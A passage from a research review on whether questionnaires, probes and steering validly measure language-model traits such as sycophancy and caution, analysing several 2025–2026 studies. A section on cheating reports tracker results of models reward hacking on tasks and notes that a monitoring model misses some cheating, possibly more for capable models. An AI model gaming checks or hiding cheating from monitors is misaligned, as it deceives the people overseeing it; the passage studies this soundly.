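Access to activations seems to answer Eronen's argument most directly, because it replaces both indirect manipulation and indirect measurement, but it doesn't ensure that an intervention changes only the intended trait. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations and, at the layer where it does so, leaves all components orthogonal to that direction unchanged. No intervention on a human mind is nearly this precise. However, the direction may represent sycophancy alone, or sycophancy mixed with warmth and a few habits of phrasing, depending on the examples used to derive it. For Llama, a probe derived from one kind of sycophancy predicted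 the other poorly.

The circle can also return here in a purely arithmetical form. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$ before converting the result into a probability. Suppose that a researcher steers a model along the probe's own direction, by an amount $\alpha$, and then uses the same probe at the same layer to check whether the steering worked. The new result is

$$w \cdot \left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert.$$

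Steering a model along a linear sycophancy probe's weight vector $w$, with a step of length $\alpha$, raises the probe's logit by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ whatever the model does next. If that increase is 3, a conversation that the probe had rated at 50% sycophantic moves to 95%. A probe fitted to randomly assigned labels would pass the same check, so evidence that steering changed sycophancy has to come from another source, such as the model's replies.

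Experiments on language models therefore avoid some of the obstacles Eronen describes and reduce others. Researchers can hold background conditions fixed, check the manipulation without affecting the outcome, and search for side effects on a scale impossible with people. But they can find only side effects they have measures for, and a measure of warmth or caution needs validating as much as a measure of sycophancy does.

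## Studies that compare existing models

A researcher can take models that already differ and check whether two measures rank them in the same order. This requires no intervention, so there are no side effects, but the models differ in many ways at once. Most of these comparisons use self-reports and behaviour, because probe scores are hard to compare between models whose activations differ.

### Self-reports and behaviour in 25 models

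Several studies had already found that models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour poorly. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) cites one of them, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues), as evidence that self-reported traits correlate only weakly with behaviour. Jung and colleagues used tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. A weak correlation with such a test may mean that models' descriptions of themselves are uninformative, or that traits that describe people do not describe how models differ.

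Contreras tried to rule out the second explanation with items about habits that language models actually have, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models rated 240 statements and also answered 60 multiple-choice scenarios. A factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, then reduced the statements to 100 items in five scales:

- responsiveness, or adapting to the user (29 items)
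- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement (26)
- guardedness, or caution and refusal (16)
- boldness, or originality and readiness to give opinions (10)
- verbosity, or adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help (19)

The scales were excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how well the items in a scale agree, was at least 0.93 for each. Contreras also found the same five groups in a separate half of the data.

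To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each scale. In one, a user plans to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. In another, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell. Each model answered each prompt five times, which gave 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings, covering 300 of these responses. They judged, for instance, whether the model had held back from engaging with the request. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the responses except those from their own developer's models.

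The correlations across the 25 models were as follows:

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
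| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** | | |

People and model judges agreed fairly well, so the models' behaviour differs in ways that observers can see. Self-reports hardly tracked those differences. The average correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), and the interval excludes even a moderate average correlation. The results for single scales are much less certain. For example, the interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47.

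The last two columns correct for noise in the ratings, which could have hidden a real relation. Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves and correlated the halves across models, which gave reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62. The self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable. For guardedness, noise of this size would limit the correlation to about 0.78, so the observed correlation of $-0.14$ becomes $-0.14/0.78 \approx -0.18$ after correction. This correction can enlarge a moderate correlation considerably but changes one near zero only slightly.

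### The exception and the most informative null

For verbosity, noise limits the correlation to about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that. Within single prompts, the correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.35 for how often it offered further help. Since the items are mostly about disclaimers, preambles and offers, the scale may measure a habit of adding extras rather than writing at length.

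A single model contributes much of the correlation. GPT-5.4 Nano rated itself 3.7 standard deviations less verbose than the average model, and people rated it 1.8 standard deviations below average. The product of those two scores, divided by 24, contributes about 0.27 to $r$. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. This is weak evidence that models can report on their own verbosity.

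The null result for guardedness looks the most informative because people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five, and people and model judges agreed on it most closely. Yet Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average (−0.32 standard deviations), while people rated it far above average (+1.92). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as very unguarded (−1.98), while people rated it slightly above average (+0.27).

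Contreras suggests that training may lead models to call themselves careful regardless of how cautious they are, because caution carries more moral weight than length. This doesn't fit the self-reports very well, because the models described themselves quite differently. Their average guardedness scores ranged from 2.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash on the five-point scale, but these differences didn't match what people saw.

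### Why self-reports agreed with model judges

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. If Contreras had used only model judges, the scale would have seemed valid.

Suppose that one trait lay behind all three scores, and that self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings correlated with it at $a$, $b$ and $c$, none of them negative. Their correlations with one another would then be $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$. Multiplying the two that involve the judges gives

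$$ac \times bc = abc^2 \le ab,$$

because $c^2$ can't exceed 1. Self-reports and people's ratings should therefore correlate at no less than $0.53 \times 0.59 \approx 0.31$. The observed 0.18 is lower, which suggests that self-reports and judges share something that people's ratings lack. With 25 models, however, the shortfall could be chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. A direct test of the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 gave $p = 0.042$, which would not survive a correction for testing five scales.

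If the difference is real, obvious features of style don't explain it. After Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges rose to 0.67. Contreras thinks training may have given the models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. Whatever the cause, two measures that both come from language models can share method variance, which researchers can detect by adding a third measure that comes from people.

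### A test for response bias

Self-reports may also fail because of response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of a scale or choose a particular labelled option whatever the question is. Agree bias is the most familiar form. Meyer and colleagues found a way to estimate how much of the difference between models comes from response bias, using items that point in opposite directions.

A forward-keyed item for sycophancy might be "I tend to praise users' work even when it is poor". A reverse-keyed item might be "I point out mistakes even when users will be disappointed". A sycophantic model should agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas a model with a strong agree bias would agree with both. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of model $i$ to item $j$ as

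$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is $+1$ for forward items and $-1$ for reversed ones. Averaging over many items of each kind removes most of the noise and leaves

$$\bar{F}_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad \bar{R}_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i.$$

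The bias has the same sign in both averages, while the trait has opposite signs. Across models, their covariance is therefore

$$\operatorname{cov}(\bar{F}, \bar{R}) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2,$$

which is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If models differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reversed averages, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent, both averages have variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so the correlation $\rho$ between them gives the share of the variance due to bias:

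$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

The same equations give estimates for a single model. On a five-point scale, a model that averages 4 on both forward and reversed items has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of $+1$. A model that averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reversed items has a trait estimate of 4 and no bias.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, 46 of them open-weight, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation between average answers to forward and reversed items was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The other four traits showed the same pattern. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% of the variance between people.

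Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations remained positive without those models (0.55 to 0.74). Dropping reversed items that contain negations barely changed the result, so difficulty with negation doesn't explain it. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so training models to please users is not an obvious explanation.

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant. Across the 14 instruments with enough reversed items, average bias was 0.23 for the ten proprietary models, 0.48 for the open models, and 0.09 for the average human profile.

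Bias can account for a large share of the variance without being large itself, because its share also rises when the trait varies little. In this sample, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint. Many of the questionnaire's items, such as "I like to go to parties", are also written for respondents with a body and a social life. Models might vary more on a trait that suits them better, which would lower the share due to bias even if their answering habits stayed the same. The 81–90% figure describes these models answering this questionnaire and can't be generalized to every self-report.

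Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries. A preference for the option labelled "B" can look like a taste for risk if B is always the risky choice. Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers appeared less consistent when a larger share of the items was reversed, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. When all or nearly all the items ran in one direction, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. With balanced items, the consistency largely disappeared, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one of the lottery tasks. Behavioural tests with fixed answer options can therefore have the same problem as questionnaires.

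### Whether response bias explains the null result

Contreras wrote about half of the original items in reverse, which should have controlled agree bias, but the factor analysis regrouped the items so that each scale's items were all scored in the same direction. Agreement raises the score on every retained item for guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and lowers it on every retained item for responsiveness and deference. A habit of agreeing would therefore be indistinguishable from the trait on all five scales. The high values of Cronbach's alpha match what Meyer and colleagues found for scales of this kind.

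Some of the groupings are hard to explain by content. A model scores higher on responsiveness for disagreeing that it treats instructions as "a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also for disagreeing that it follows instructions exactly as stated. It scores higher on boldness for agreeing that it states things plainly without qualifying language, and also for agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. Contreras acknowledges that a bias toward agreeing may have inflated the scales' consistency, but reports that the forward and reversed items within each scale differed by at most 0.22 points. That comparison doesn't show that the final scales are balanced, because "reversed" there refers to how the items were first written or how they loaded on the factor.

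To estimate how much such a bias would lower the correlation between self-reports and ratings, suppose that the people's ratings reflect only the trait that a scale is meant to measure and the noise that Contreras found in them. Without response bias, the correlation would average about 0.66. If bias accounts for a share $\pi$ of the variance in self-reports, the correlation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\pi}$. With the shares that Meyer and colleagues found, the expected correlation is only 0.21 to 0.29. Contreras observed 0.09, with an upper limit of 0.18, so a bias this strong would explain most of the shortfall but probably not all of it. Correcting for unreliability wouldn't reveal the bias, because a stable habit of agreeing is perfectly reliable.

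The bias may not have been as strong in Contreras's sample, which contained fewer small models. These models also answered the Big Five Inventory, a human personality questionnaire with reversed items for every trait. For extraversion, alpha was 0.93 for the forward items alone and 0.17 for the full scale, much like the results of Meyer and colleagues. But the full scales for the other four traits had alphas between 0.63 and 0.80, which would be unlikely if the bias dominated the answers.

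The correlations between Contreras's own scales are also mixed evidence for a general habit of agreeing. Such a habit should produce negative correlations between responsiveness and boldness and between deference and guardedness, and a positive one between responsiveness and deference. All three correlations had the predicted sign, at −0.63, −0.64 and 0.43. The other seven correlations between scales should also have been substantial, but none exceeded 0.28 in size.

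The scenario questions are a further reason to doubt that agree bias is the whole explanation. Models chose among four responses presented in random order, so agree bias could not affect their answers. It should also largely cancel in the original sets of 20 statements, about half of which were reversed. Yet the models' rankings on statements and scenarios about the same habit were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Removing agree bias apparently isn't enough to make two kinds of self-report match each other, let alone match behaviour.

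The null result for guardedness is the most informative of the nulls, but it is less secure than the reliability of the ratings suggests. Raters judged whether a model held back from the request, while only six of the 16 questionnaire items are about refusing or being wary of misuse. The rest include "I present risks matter-of-factly without amplifying their emotional weight" and a statement about keeping a functional tone. An earlier version of the analysis reverse-scored the ten items that aren't about refusal, and Contreras reported a positive correlation for guardedness. That scoring was an error, given how the items had grouped, but it would have partly cancelled out any bias towards agreeing with items. The correct scores also gave a positive correlation of 0.35 on the four prompts designed to test guardedness, though the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.62.

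Contreras has released the data, so researchers could apply the test from Meyer and colleagues to the original, balanced sets of items. A negative correlation between the averages of forward and reversed items would show that the trait varies more than the bias. If balanced scores still failed to predict behaviour in that case, response bias would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Stable differences once bias is removed

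The word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff indicates that models have stable differences, even if bias dominates questionnaires. Ten open models produced about 75 million ratings of more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, moral or masculine their meanings are.

On average, 16.9% of the variance came from a model's specific reactions to particular words rather than its general tendency to rate high or low. The share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. In data simulated without such reactions, the share stayed below 0.04%. A model's unusual reactions on one quality were also predicted 1.7 to 3.4 times as well by its own reactions on the other 13 as by another model's.

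These differences concern particular words, so they don't show that models differ in a lasting tendency such as sycophancy. The method also counts every overall difference between models as bias, even if one model's higher ratings for excitement reflect a real difference rather than a habit of giving high ratings. Reversed items can separate these possibilities, at least for agree bias, but only one of the 14 qualities, how positive a word is, had a comparable pair of ratings. The models rated positivity and negativity separately, and the researchers subtracted the second rating from the first. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences they found predict anything about what models do elsewhere.

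### How widely behaviour can vary

Models often answer questionnaires similarly. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models from several developers. Nearly all described themselves as fair, cooperative and emotionally stable, and rejected statements that endorsed dominance or cruelty. The models still differed, but their scores covered only part of each scale.

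Behaviour can vary far more than that. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without really doing it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences arose without experimenters instructing any model to cheat.

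Such a wide range would make cheating a good subject for a validation study. If a self-report measure of honesty couldn't distinguish a model that cheats in 1% of cases from one that cheats in 60%, restricted range would not explain the failure. Scores on other tests could also be used to check discriminant validity. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* notes that a model's performance depends heavily on what the test measures. Two Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, with attacks succeeding only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. They belong to a newer generation than the Google model that cheated most, so the contrast may reflect different training as well as different traits.

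The spread in cheating rates doesn't show that cheating is a single disposition. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward even if the task isn't done. A model could have learned to cheat only on the kinds of checks it encountered in training, and 25 scenarios cover a limited range of them.

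Measures of cheating also contain errors. In its evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of what other models did. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because some cheating escapes detection. The missed cheating would not change the ranking of models if they all hid it equally well, but it would make the more capable models look too honest if they hid it better than the others.

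### Ranking the models that people use

Comparing existing models directly tests whether a user, company or regulator can use a measure to find out which available model has more of some trait. An experiment that makes one model more or less guarded can't show this, because it doesn't test the differences between available models. Contreras's results suggest that nobody should choose a cautious model by asking models how cautious they are. This holds even if response bias caused the scale to fail, because its scores would still be a poor guide until someone repaired it.

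A ranking alone can't show why the scale failed. The models' answers may contain no information about their habits, or they may contain some that bias conceals. The answers may also accurately describe how the models behave in a questionnaire-like setting but not in ordinary conversation. Contreras mentions this last possibility because the statements and the prompts differed in format as well as content.

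A questionnaire that ranked the 25 models correctly might still, like the hypothetical word counter, measure something that accompanies the trait rather than the trait itself. That would matter little for choosing among those models, but it could mislead a developer who retrained one of them.

### Related models

Contreras notes that an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would require about 50 models. Models from the same developer provide less information than unrelated ones, but how much less varies, so no single correction would suit all related models. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical questionnaire profiles, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-Lite, had clearly different ones.

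Contreras's sample includes 12 models from four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek) and one model from each of 13 others. To see how much any one developer affected the results, Contreras repeated the factor analysis, leaving out one developer at a time. At least 90 of the 100 items stayed in their original groups every time. The verbosity scale changed most. Without OpenAI's four models, its similarity to the original was 0.61 (0.95 or more counts as equivalent). Leaving out a developer didn't reverse the sign of any correlation of 0.20 or more between self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings.

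This check would show if a result depends on one company, but it can't detect influences that many companies share, such as training on largely the same internet text or rewarding a similar tone.

Similarity among models from the same developer distorts the precision of a correlation mainly when it affects both measures. All three Anthropic models described themselves as less guarded than average, by 0.9 to 2.5 standard deviations. People rated one below average in guardedness, one slightly above and one well above, so only the self-reports clustered. When models from the same developer cluster on both measures, as might happen with cheating, a few developers can produce most of a correlation. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking.

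### Capability and post-training as confounders

Capability could plausibly affect both self-reports and ratings. In Contreras's data, the three Claude models rated themselves highest on responsiveness, and two smaller models, Phi 4 and Gemma 3 27B, were near the bottom. More capable models may write answers that judges consider more responsive, and may also be better at recognising which questionnaire answers describe a good assistant. These effects could contribute to the correlation of 0.53 between self-reports and model judges' ratings even if no model has insight into its own behaviour.

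Response bias can link capability to self-reports as well. Proprietary models tend to show less of this bias, so a scale with items in only one direction may partly rank models by capability. A trait that improves or worsens with capability would then correlate with the scale even if the scale did not measure that trait.

Confounders can also hide a relation. Suppose some companies train their models to decline risky requests and, separately, to describe themselves as open to difficult topics. Their models would then refuse more than other companies' models but describe themselves as less guarded. Within each company, models that refuse more might still describe themselves as more guarded. The two patterns could cancel, leaving an overall correlation close to Contreras's −0.14.

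Comparing only models from the same company would remove differences between companies' methods as a confounder, but it would discard most of the data. In Contreras's sample, the 12 models from the four larger families provide only eight independent within-family differences, and the other 13 models provide none. Capability would also remain a confounder, because a company's newer and older models differ in capability.

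Researchers can adjust statistically only for confounders they have measured, and companies publish little about post-training. Contreras tested whether self-reports depended on the developer's region, the model's size, or two features of its architecture, all of which are public. After correction for multiple tests, none of these predicted scores on any of the five scales. This is only weak evidence against confounding, because the groups were small and the test did not include details of post-training, which probably matter most.

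### No defined population of models

Researchers have no defined population of models to sample from, so they set their own rules for choosing them. Contreras chose models to cover a range of sizes, countries and designs, then replaced three of the planned ones because of access problems. Meyer and colleagues tried to include nearly every open, instruction-trained model on the Hugging Face website with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This rule is clearer, but it gives a little-used 1-billion-parameter model the same weight as a model with many millions of users. These choices can change a correlation considerably, and none is correct for every purpose.

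The supply of models is limited too. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that too few language models exist to estimate even one parameter for each question in the large benchmarks. Federiakin instead analysed average scores on whole benchmarks, for 3,792 models from one version of a public leaderboard and 1,543 from another. These counts may overstate the information available, because retrained versions of the same few models would add much less than independent ones. Samples this large are also available only for abilities already tested on thousands of models, and no comparable collection of self-reports and behaviour exists for sycophancy or caution.

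When models decline to answer, the sample can shrink further and become less representative. In the study by Shao and colleagues, 13% of questionnaire items produced no usable answer, with rates from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. Two models' scores on the same scale may therefore be based on different items. The study by Contreras had almost no refusals, perhaps because its items were not about human feelings and experiences.

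The population of models also changes quickly. Contreras collected the data in March and April 2026, from models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. By December, Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A measure that ranked the earlier models well might fail on their successors if developers had changed how they train models to talk about themselves, so researchers have to repeat this kind of validation as new models replace old ones.

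## Studies that vary prompts, settings and personas

A researcher who treats each prompt as a separate respondent can get thousands of cases from one model, without waiting for developers to release more models. But the differences between these cases come largely from text the researcher chose, and that text can make two measures agree even if they don't capture a disposition of the model.

### One model as 1,250 respondents

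*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) covers 18 models. The first version was posted in 2023. Each prompt combined one of 50 short biographies, one of five phrases introducing a questionnaire item and one of five wordings of the answer scale, which gave $50 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}250$ simulated respondents per model. Each respondent completed two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, that measure the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each item had a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

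The researchers required the two questionnaires to correlate at 0.60 or more on the same trait, averaged over the five traits. They also required this figure to exceed the average correlation between different traits, ignoring signs, by at least 0.40. The results for six of the models were as follows:

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (no instruction training) | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
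| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Most of this agreement could come from the biographies. Many mention only hobbies, jobs and pets, but some state a trait outright, such as "I'm usually very shy" or "People notice how organized I am". A model that has just read that its character is shy should give low ratings on both extraversion scales. High correlations then show that the model can work out what a character is like and answer consistently as that character, which it can do without being extraverted or introverted itself.

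The differences between models fit this explanation. None of the models without instruction training passed, and among the others, larger models generally did better. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that whatever makes models good at following instructions and understanding language also helps them emulate personality. The questionnaires therefore seem to measure an assigned character well.

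The 25 versions of each biography are close to repeats, so the study has about 50 independent cases per model rather than 1,250. With 50 cases, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.94, which is still very high, so the agreement is real, though its source remains unclear.

Both measures are also questionnaires with similar items, which puts the comparison near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. A model may answer two items consistently because it recognises that they concern the same trait. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with eight open models and the same 44-item questionnaire, without biographies. They rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after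 others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained an average of 49% of the variance in a model's item scores in the original version and 24% in the rewritten version, and the figure fell for all eight models. On a questionnaire about values, it fell less, from 53% to 43%, and the decline was not statistically significant.

### Predicting text written in character

Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that two questionnaires might agree because they shared a method, so they added a test on written text. They used lists of adjectives to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels. A prompt for fairly high extraversion used adjectives such as "energetic" and "talkative", and one for slightly low extraversion used phrases such as "a bit introverted" and "a bit silent". They combined 45 such profiles with the 50 biographies to make 2,250 prompts. Under each prompt,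 four models completed the longer questionnaire and wrote social media updates, and separate software estimated personality from the updates.

The questionnaire scores correlated with the software's estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*).

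The adjectives alone could produce a correlation of this size. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the prompted level correlated at about 0.96 with the questionnaire and 0.68 with the text, averaged over the five traits. If the two scores had nothing in common except the prompt, they would correlate at about

$$0.96 \times 0.68 \approx 0.65.$$

The comparison with 0.67 is rough, because the two figures in the product are rank correlations for prompts that target the trait in question, whereas the 0.67 covers all the prompts and all four models. Still, the comparison leaves little need for further explanation. It is also unsurprising that the figure is higher for models than for people, since only the models were given a list of adjectives to act out.

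A better test would hold the prompted level fixed. Each level of extraversion has 50 prompts that differ only in their biographies. If questionnaire scores still predicted the text among those 50, the adjectives could not explain the agreement, although the biographies could.

The experiment does show that assigned traits affect more than questionnaire answers. The correlation between prompted levels and text, which is a retrodictive validity, averages 0.68 to 0.82 per model. But a social media update written in character is close to a self-description, so a harder test is whether the same kind of prompt changes what a model does in a task that doesn't ask it to express a personality.

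### Associations across neutral settings

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-reports with their behaviour in tasks that psychologists had designed for people. Twelve instruction-trained models answered the 44-item personality questionnaire and another on self-regulation (the ability to control one's own behaviour). The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, implicit social bias, two aspects of honesty about confidence, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model resolves a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and is scored on how often it switches.

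For most pairs of traits and tasks, research on people gave an expected direction for the association, such as more agreeable people conforming more. In language models, only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%.

This is easy to misread as a finding that models which call themselves agreeable are no more sycophantic than others. Han and colleagues didn't compare models in this test. They ran each model under 27 combinations of three neutral system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds, and fitted a separate regression for each model and task. For run $i$, it has roughly the form

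$$B_i = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k S_{ki} + u_{\text{temperature}} + u_{\text{prompt}} + e_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the behaviour score, $S_{ki}$ is the self-report on trait $k$, and the $u$ terms adjust for the average effect of each temperature and system prompt. Much of what remains is variation between runs that share a temperature and a prompt and differ only in their seed.

A lasting disposition should hardly vary between such runs, so this regression could give the same result even if self-reports ranked the twelve models perfectly. Contreras's comparison of 25 models bears more directly on whether self-reports rank models correctly. Han and colleagues also found that instruction training reduced the variability of self-reports by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. A stable trait should produce stable self-reports, but lower variability also makes it harder for the regression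 to detect a relationship.

The results show that small fluctuations in self-reports predict behaviour in matching runs poorly. The 24% exceeds the 5% expected by chance if the tests were well calibrated, so neutral settings may have moved some self-reports and behaviours together, but in no consistent direction.

Qwen3 235B was the only one of the twelve models whose confidence interval excluded 50%, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. If the models were independent and none had a real relation, at least one would still have an interval entirely above 50% about a quarter of the time.

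### Questionnaires about a specific behaviour

Broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked whether the weak results came from the models or from the questionnaires. They compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour. The theory holds that people act on intentions, which depend on attitudes, perceived social pressure and a sense of control. The questionnaire's items name the behaviour and the situation. For the card game, an item measures the model's intention to turn over cards carefully, whereas a Big Five item might measure its caution in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

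Eleven models did four tasks: the card game and tests of sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. In the honesty task, a model answers factual questions, rates its confidence and later rates it again. The researchers gave the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones, and varied either neutral settings or personas.

In shared conversations with neutral settings, the Big Five predicted nothing. The best average correlation for any trait was 0.06 to 0.07 in the three tasks other than implicit bias. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, and two of those ran in the unexpected direction. The specific questionnaire did much better, as the first column of results shows:

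| Task and questionnaire scale | Self-report and behaviour, same session | Self-report and behaviour, separate sessions | Self-report, between sessions | Behaviour, between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

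All the figures are within-model correlations, averaged over the eleven models. Separating the sessions eliminated the correlation for sycophancy but only reduced it for honesty. Averaged across the tasks, the correlation stayed clearly positive in separate sessions for only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen3 235B, the apparent exception in the earlier study, the average fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

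### A common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues explain the pattern with two mechanisms. One is a common cause, meaning a stable state of the model, presumably produced by training, that shapes both the self-report and the behaviour. The other is priming, their term for carry-over within a conversation. They attribute the sycophancy result to priming and the results for honesty and implicit bias, which persisted when the conversation changed, mainly to a common cause.

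The best evidence for priming is how often models adopted the other party's opinion. They did so 55% of the time without a questionnaire in the conversation, 43% of the time after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and almost never after one about exercising independent judgement. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which has no items about how to handle disagreement, reduced the rate to 17%. It also raised the average number of cards that models turned over in the card game from 8.9 to 13.2.

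Researchers who ask a model about itself and then test it in the same conversation may measure behaviour that its users will never see. For sycophancy, this error would make the tested models look safer than they are. Using the same conversation also produces a stronger correlation between self-reports and behaviour, so researchers who looked only for agreement between the two would choose the misleading design.

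These rates don't show which part of the questionnaire matters. The model's answers might commit it to a position, or the questions might be enough on their own because they name a policy. Editing only the answers in the transcript would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the policy wording contributes

The correlations depend largely on the wording of the questionnaire, which makes them weaker evidence for a common cause than they appear. Each model was tested under 27 combinations of settings, each with two versions of the questionnaire, for a total of 54 conditions. For sycophancy, one version asks about independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain. The behaviour score measures how well the model's conduct fits whichever policy the questionnaire named. The data therefore include manipulated variance from the questionnaire's wording as well as incidental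 variance from temperatures, seeds and system prompts.

Manipulated variance dominates in three of the four tasks. In Kocielnik and colleagues' plots for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the points form two separate clouds, one per policy, and the researchers acknowledge that the correlation reflects the gap between them. Only risk-taking shows a smooth trend within each policy. The Big Five questionnaire has no policy versions, so no comparable gap could produce a correlation. Its scores also hardly varied in a repeatable way. A model's openness scores from two sessions with the same settings correlated at only 0.01.

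To control for general answering habits, the researchers also subtracted each score under one policy from the score under the other, with the settings held constant, and correlated the differences. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for risk-taking but fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy. Self-reported sycophancy and behaviour could still be linked, because if the wording moved both by similar amounts under all settings, the remaining differences would be noise, as in Bach's simulations of fear learning. But the result means that the 0.47 is evidence about two questionnaire wordings, repeated 27 times per model.

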